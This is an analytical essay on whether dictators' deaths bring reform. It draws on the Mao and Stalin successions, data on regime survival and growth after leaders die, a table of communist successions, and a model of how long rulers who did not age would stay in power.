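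This scenario weakens some explanations of the reforms more than others. A consensus among senior leaders would have mattered little if the Four had locked those leaders up, and officials would have had far fewer chances to study foreign economies. But villagers had evaded radical campaigns for years, and Zhang had been unable to stop them, so some of the rural economy might have moved gradually towards the market under the Four too, illegally and with periodic crackdowns.

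Mao's death therefore made reform possible, but continued radicalism also remained possible until the Gang of Four were arrested. Reform was probably more likely, since the Four had few friends in the army and most veteran officials loathed what they stood for, so a government led by them might not have lasted. But reform had better odds because of what the Cultural Revolution had done to the Party and the country. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, goes further, arguing that there would have been no reform without the Cultural Revolution, because only a failure on that scale could persuade the leadership to try things it had considered inconceivable.

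### The Soviet check

Stalin's successors in the Soviet Union moved even faster. Within weeks of his death, Lavrenty Beria, who had run his secret police, was freeing prisoners and banning torture. Nobody had time to persuade the leadership to change course, and Beria was no humanitarian, so the simplest explanation is that Stalin's lieutenants already wanted relief from the repression and had not dared to ask for it.

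Evidence about the rest of the group supports this. Torigian finds a clear consensus that the country should abandon Stalin's practices and a narrower dispute over what to say about Stalin himself. Vyacheslav Molotov, often remembered as the die-hard Stalinist, supported most of the official pardons of Stalin's victims before Khrushchev purged him in 1957. He agreed that the Party should admit Stalin's mistakes and objected only to the idea that Stalin had done nothing right. The pardons did not speed up after Khrushchev defeated Molotov and the other supposed Stalinists, which suggests that those men had not been holding them back.

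Ordinary people did not force the Soviet leaders to reform. Many Soviet citizens mourned Stalin, as Bonnell reports from Sheila Fitzpatrick's book, and some opposed the reforms, partly because the camps had released hardened criminals along with dissidents. Fitzpatrick also treats Beria's fall as a setback for reformers across the Soviet bloc. But the amnesty came before his fall and Khrushchev's speech came after it, so the direction of policy seems to have depended less on who won the power struggle in Moscow than it did in Beijing.

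Both cases therefore support Caplan's claim that the successors were unwilling to keep making the necessary sacrifices. But both are unusual because Stalin and Mao had terrorized their own lieutenants, who had personal reasons to want the terror to end. A dictator who kept his elite safe and rich while repressing everyone else might leave successors with no such wish.

### How long the reforms lasted

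Minxin Pei doubts that Mao's death settled much. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), an interview about his book *The Broken China Dream*, he argues that Deng's generation kept the institutions of totalitarian rule and suspended its practices. Mass terror stopped, the ideology weakened and no new Mao appeared, but the Party still controlled the army, the police and the state, and a later leader could use those institutions again.

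Pei thinks the Party came close to taking a different path in 1987. Deng had approved a set of political reforms for Zhao Ziyang to carry out as Party leader, but the Central Committee did not agree to them. In retrospect, Pei puts the chance of success at less than half. The Tiananmen protests and massacre followed eighteen months later. Deng and his colleagues made rules to constrain future leaders because they wanted to prevent another Mao. But a dictatorship is bad at enforcing rules on itself, and Deng would not accept a free press, independent courts or civil society as outside enforcers. The wealth that reform created then paid for surveillance and bought the loyalty of new elites.

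Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. According to Pei, he purged his rivals through an anti-corruption campaign, tightened control of social media, had the Party name him its "core", and then cracked down on Xinjiang, Hong Kong and private business. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which Deng's generation had written into the constitution in 1982. Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the Party and the army, had no such limit. In spring 2026 Pei still described Xi's rule as open-ended. The Party usually promotes an heir at a congress, and the next one is due in autumn 2027.

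"Totalitarian" may be too strong a word for today's China. Pei's own test has six conditions: a party that controls the state and all its forces, an all-embracing ideology, systematic terror, a leader with a personality cult, a controlled economy and controlled information. He says China now meets four or five of them, and he describes its private sector as big and dynamic. He also does not think that Deng's choices made Xi himself inevitable. Xi finished last among the alternate members elected to the Central Committee in 1997, and Pei thinks Li Keqiang, who became premier rather than top leader, would have been a colourless caretaker. But Pei thinks the system was highly likely to produce a ruthless leader of some kind.

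Torigian made the best counterargument in 2023, before Pei's book appeared. He thinks Deng also ruled as a strongman, so Xi had less of a thaw to reverse. He considers Xi in some ways more of an institutionalizer than Deng, who ran the country from his living room without ever heading the Party or the government. He also thinks much of Xi's repression is meant to prevent another Cultural Revolution, which Xi regards as a catastrophe. Xi was among the teenagers Mao sent to the countryside, and Torigian reports that one of Xi's sisters was persecuted to death.

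The two scholars agree more than their labels suggest. Both hold that the Party's concentration of power survived Mao's death, and they differ mainly over how far Deng's generation relaxed it in practice. The economic changes have lasted better. Most villages still farm under the household system of the early 1980s, according to Unger, although in the past decade and a half officials have pressed many of them to lease their land to agribusiness.

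Pei expects Xi's attempt to revive totalitarian rule to fail eventually, because hardly anyone in the Party still believes in the ideology. He thinks what follows will depend more on how badly Xi has damaged China than on when Xi leaves, with greater damage making a swing back towards openness more likely.

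## How often a ruler's death changes a regime

Most rulers who die in office leave their regimes standing. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined all 79 dictators who died of natural causes while in power between 1946 and 2012. A year later, 87% of their regimes were still there. When dictators left in other ways, through coups, revolts or term limits for example, only 43% of regimes lasted the year. After five years the figures were 76% and 32%, according to the two political scientists' own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

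The researchers' explanation starts with time in power. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. By then a ruler has usually surrounded himself with people who benefit from the system and have had plenty of chances to turn on him. When he dies, they "have a strong incentive to converge on the selection of a successor", according to the study, as quoted in a university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). They could lose everything if they quarrel. A ruling party helps because it gives them somewhere to bargain. Only 6% of regimes with strong institutions collapsed when the ruler died, against 22% of those built around one man. Coups followed 6% of natural deaths and 32% of other exits.

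Democracy was rarer still. About ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and 70% of those gave way to another dictatorship, which leaves roughly three deaths that led to democracy. The exact numbers depend on how one classifies doubtful cases. In an earlier essay, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz put the share of surviving regimes at 92%, also for 79 deaths. (The text of the essay says "almost never".)

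The comparison with other exits makes death look more stabilizing than it is. People who overthrow a ruler often mean to overthrow his regime too, so regimes seldom survive revolts. It is better to compare death with ordinary years. Geddes and colleagues followed 280 autocratic regimes through 4,587 country-years (one country in one year). By the time the records stopped in 2010, 223 of the regimes had ended, a rate of about 5% a year, or 22% over five years. On this rough calculation, a ruler's natural death raises the risk of collapse in the following year from 5% to 13%, but raises the risk over five years only from 22% to 24%. Regimes whose rulers die naturally in office are probably sturdier than most, so death may be somewhat more destabilizing than these figures suggest.

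Democracy Digest's *Russia's coming post-Putin power struggle* cites a much higher figure from Brian Taylor, a political scientist at Syracuse University, who says 56% of regimes change within five years of a ruler's death. Taylor seems to be referring only to personalist autocracies, where neither a party nor an army command constrains the ruler. If so, his figure covers a more fragile group over a longer period than the 22% above, though the gap is still large.

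### How the data classify China and the Soviet Union

*all_gwf_periods*, a published extract from the data that Frantz built with Geddes and Wright, lists one Chinese regime from 1949 onwards and one Soviet regime from 1917 to 1991, so neither Mao's death nor Stalin's appears in it as a change of regime.

The Third Plenum met 27 months after Mao died, so a one-year window would miss it. A five-year window includes the plenum, the special economic zones and the spread of household farming, but Mao's death still counts as no regime change because the Communist Party never lost power. The 87% figure is therefore good evidence against the idea that a ruler's death usually brings down his regime, but it doesn't show whether a death allows a surviving regime to liberalize, as happened in both of Caplan's cases.

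Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that liberalization seldom follows soon after a ruler's death, and their earlier essay adds that a country's longer-term prospects do not improve either. Their example is Syria, where Bashar al-Assad took over when his father died in 2000. He began by freeing political prisoners and easing controls on the press, until powerful men from his father's time blocked him. This is a plausible account of how reform fails, and China fits it as the opposite case, since the people most likely to block reform there were under arrest within a month of Mao's death. But one country cannot establish how often liberalization follows a ruler's death, and the percentages Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give are for regimes, coups and protests, not liberalization.

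A count of regimes that survive their ruler's death can miss large changes within them, as the case of Uzbekistan shows. President Islam Karimov died in September 2016, and two months later Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used the smooth handover to Shavkat Mirziyoyev as a typical case of a ruler's death changing nothing. Mirziyoyev went on to free political prisoners, let the currency trade freely and wind down forced labour in the cotton harvest, while keeping a firm hold on power.

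Treisman (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, comes closer to measuring gradual political change. He used a 21-point scale of democracy to track changes over periods of up to twenty years between 1875 and 2004. Richer dictatorships tended to become more democratic, but mainly after the leader had changed, and the pattern was strongest after peaceful handovers and natural deaths. Treisman attributes this to rulers growing more cautious the longer they stay in power, while new leaders are more willing to risk reform. He cites Franco in Spain and Brezhnev in the Soviet Union, who both died of natural causes and whose countries were much freer within ten years.

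He also lists 15 dictators under whom income per head rose by at least 150%. Ten of their countries moved towards democracy in the decade after they left power, however they left. The average gain across all 15 was 7.4 points, compared with 1.0 for non-democracies in general. Yugoslavia after Tito and China after Deng showed no gain.

These findings conflict less with the 2016 study than they seem to. A decade allows more time for change than five years, and a country can rise several points on Treisman's scale without a change of regime. The classification of the Soviet case depends heavily on the window. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985. All three deaths count as continuity over five years because the regime lasted until 1991, although the third brought Gorbachev to power. A longer window has the opposite fault, since it can count changes that the death did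 not cause. The communist governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia fell in 1989 without any ruler dying first.

Treisman finds that in very poor countries, a new leader makes no difference to democracy or is even associated with less of it. China was very poor in 1976, so this pattern would not have predicted much democratic change after Mao's death. The reforms that followed were mostly economic, and Treisman's scale does not measure economic reform.

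### Eight communist successions

Comparing Mao and Stalin with other communist rulers who died in office holds the type of regime roughly constant. The list below is incomplete but covers the best-known founders and long-serving leaders.

| Ruler and year of death | What followed in the next five years | Liberalization? | End of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin, 1924 | Limited private trade continued until about 1928, then Stalin began to force peasants into collective farms | No, the reverse | 1991 |
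| Stalin, 1953 | Amnesties, release of political prisoners, end of mass terror | Yes | 1991 |
| Mao, 1976 | Market reforms, end of the Cultural Revolution | Yes, mainly economic | Still in power |
| Tito, 1980 | Rotating collective presidency, debt crisis | Little | 1990 |
| Hoxha, 1985 | Cautious adjustments under Ramiz Alia | Little | 1991 |
| Le Duan, 1986 | Vietnam's Party adopted market reforms (Doi Moi) five months later | Yes, mainly economic | Still in power |
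| Kim Il-sung, 1994 | His son Kim Jong-il took over; famine; priority for the army | No | Still in power |
| Kim Jong-il, 2011 | His son Kim Jong-un took over; purges, some tolerance of markets | Little | Still in power |

Three of the eight deaths led to clear liberalization within five years. Le Duan's is the closest match for Mao's, though Vietnamese officials had been trying out household farming contracts since 1981, and by the time he died they also had the example of neighboring China. Lenin's death fits least well with the idea that mortality limits tyranny, because it opened the way for Stalin. If Lenin had not aged, the Soviet Union might have avoided Stalin's rule, though Stalin's own death was later used as an argument for mortality.

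The Kims of North Korea came closest to solving the succession problem. A son who owes his position to his father has little reason to denounce him, and he can start ruling young. Hereditary succession is easier to arrange for founders of a ruling party than for leaders who, like Mao, rose through an existing one. Mao's eldest son had in any case died in the Korean War.

### Growth after a leader dies

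Changes in economic growth can indicate changes of policy inside a regime that stays in power. But leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so growth may recover after they leave for unrelated reasons. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used only deaths from natural causes and accidents, whose timing is close to random. They had 57 usable cases from 1945 to 2000, including democratic leaders.

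For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they needed to know how large a change to expect by chance. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ² and the years are independent, the difference between two five-year averages has variance 2σ²/5. They divided each squared change by its expected variance, after allowing for the relationship between growth in one year and the next, and averaged the results. This average should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all leaders and 1.62 for autocrats, and the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than another adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth.

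The deaths made growth change more than usual, in both directions. Across all 57 cases the average change was almost zero. Among autocrats it was a rise of 0.4 points, not significantly different from the figure for democrats. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2004), a draft from the year before, had claimed that growth rose by as much as three points a year after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders, and that countries tended to become more democratic. The smaller average in the later version gives much less support to the hope that the next ruler will be better, though it fits the view that he will be different.

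China is one of Jones and Olken's most striking cases. They put growth in income per head at 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Incomes double in about 41 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. The draft divided the period at 1978 and got 1.7% and 6.4%. Annual growth figures cannot separate the effect of Mao's death from that of the Gang of Four's arrest a month later, and can barely separate either from the effect of Deng's return.

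Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found that leaders had strong effects where there were no political parties, but found no effect where there were parties. China also fits this result poorly, since Mao led one of the largest parties in the world. Perhaps the Cultural Revolution had left the party unable to restrain him, and he ruled more like a dictator without one. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper that tries to rate individual leaders, notes that Jones and Olken's method shows that leaders matter in general but not how much any particular leader mattered.

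### When someone kills the ruler

In a 2009 paper, *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, since the difference is often a matter of luck. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because assassination attempts usually happen in troubled times. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one.

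This is the best evidence that an autocrat's sudden removal can change a regime, because it compares countries in similar trouble. But it may not apply to natural deaths. The rulers in the 2016 study had mostly outlasted their enemies, while a ruler whom people are trying to kill may already face a divided elite and an organized opposition.

Iran will be an important case. Geddes and colleagues treat the Islamic Republic under its first two Supreme Leaders, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei, as one regime. An attack killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and about a week later the clerics appointed his son Mojtaba. By the same definition, this changed the leader but not the regime. The appointment shows only that the regime survived the handover. Less than a year has passed, so neither of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's two tests can be applied yet.

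### If rulers did not age

Anders Sandberg estimates that dictators would stay in power only four years longer if they did not age. To get this figure, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to the authoritarian rulers in a database of political leaders. The hazard is the chance per year that a ruler still in power loses it, and the model estimates how much a characteristic such as age multiplies that chance. Sandberg could then remove the effect of ageing and estimate how long the same rulers would have lasted.

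A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for some years, and then slowly rises, partly because he is growing old. Sandberg puts the average time in power at about 12 years, and ending ageing would lengthen it by a third. The effect is small because few dictators in his data die of natural causes. Most are overthrown by the people around them, who have power of their own and get tired of waiting.

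Simple arithmetic shows what this result depends on. Suppose, unrealistically, that the hazard never changes. The average time in power is then 1 divided by the hazard. An average of 12 years means a hazard of 1/12, and an average of 16 years without ageing means 1/16. The difference, 1/48, is the part due to ageing, and it is a quarter of the total. Now suppose that something cuts every other risk by 90%, as loyal AI forces might. The other risks fall from 1/16 to 1/160, and the averages become:

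| | Other risks unchanged | Other risks cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers age | 12 years | 37 years |
| Rulers do not age | 16 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing adds four years in the first column and 123 in the second. The true gap would probably be wider, because the risk of dying rises steeply with age and few people who take power at 50 live another 37 years. Sandberg's estimate is reassuring only while coups, revolts and the other usual dangers remain.

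Some long-serving rulers have already escaped most of those dangers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines non-monarchical dictators since the end of the Cold War. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%, ahead of revolts at 24% and coups at 10%. Death in office accounted for 40% of exits among those who had also concentrated power in their own hands, and for half among those who were 65 or older as well. Ageing matters much more for this group than Sandberg's average implies.

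Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on long-term risks, found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring for a related reason. He cares less about the average dictator than about the rare one who might hold power for an extremely long time. If 2% of dictators could secure their countries for a thousand years or more, he argued, the historical data would probably be too sparse to show it. Such a group would also greatly raise the average. If 2% of rulers lasted a thousand years and the rest lasted 16, the mean would be about 36 years. Cotton-Barratt offered the 2% as an illustration, without evidence, but his point about the data holds for any small percentage, because every dictator so far has aged and any who might have lasted a thousand years died first.

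Nyrup's 2025 paper, *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of elected leaders has stayed at around 55. Nyrup tested three explanations. Dictators do not seem to be taking office much later in life, but they live longer thanks to better medicine and have become better at keeping power. Both parts of the hazard in Sandberg's model have therefore probably been falling, though by far less than 90%. Nyrup links the rise in dictators' ages to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. The evidence on growth is mixed, since Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after he died.
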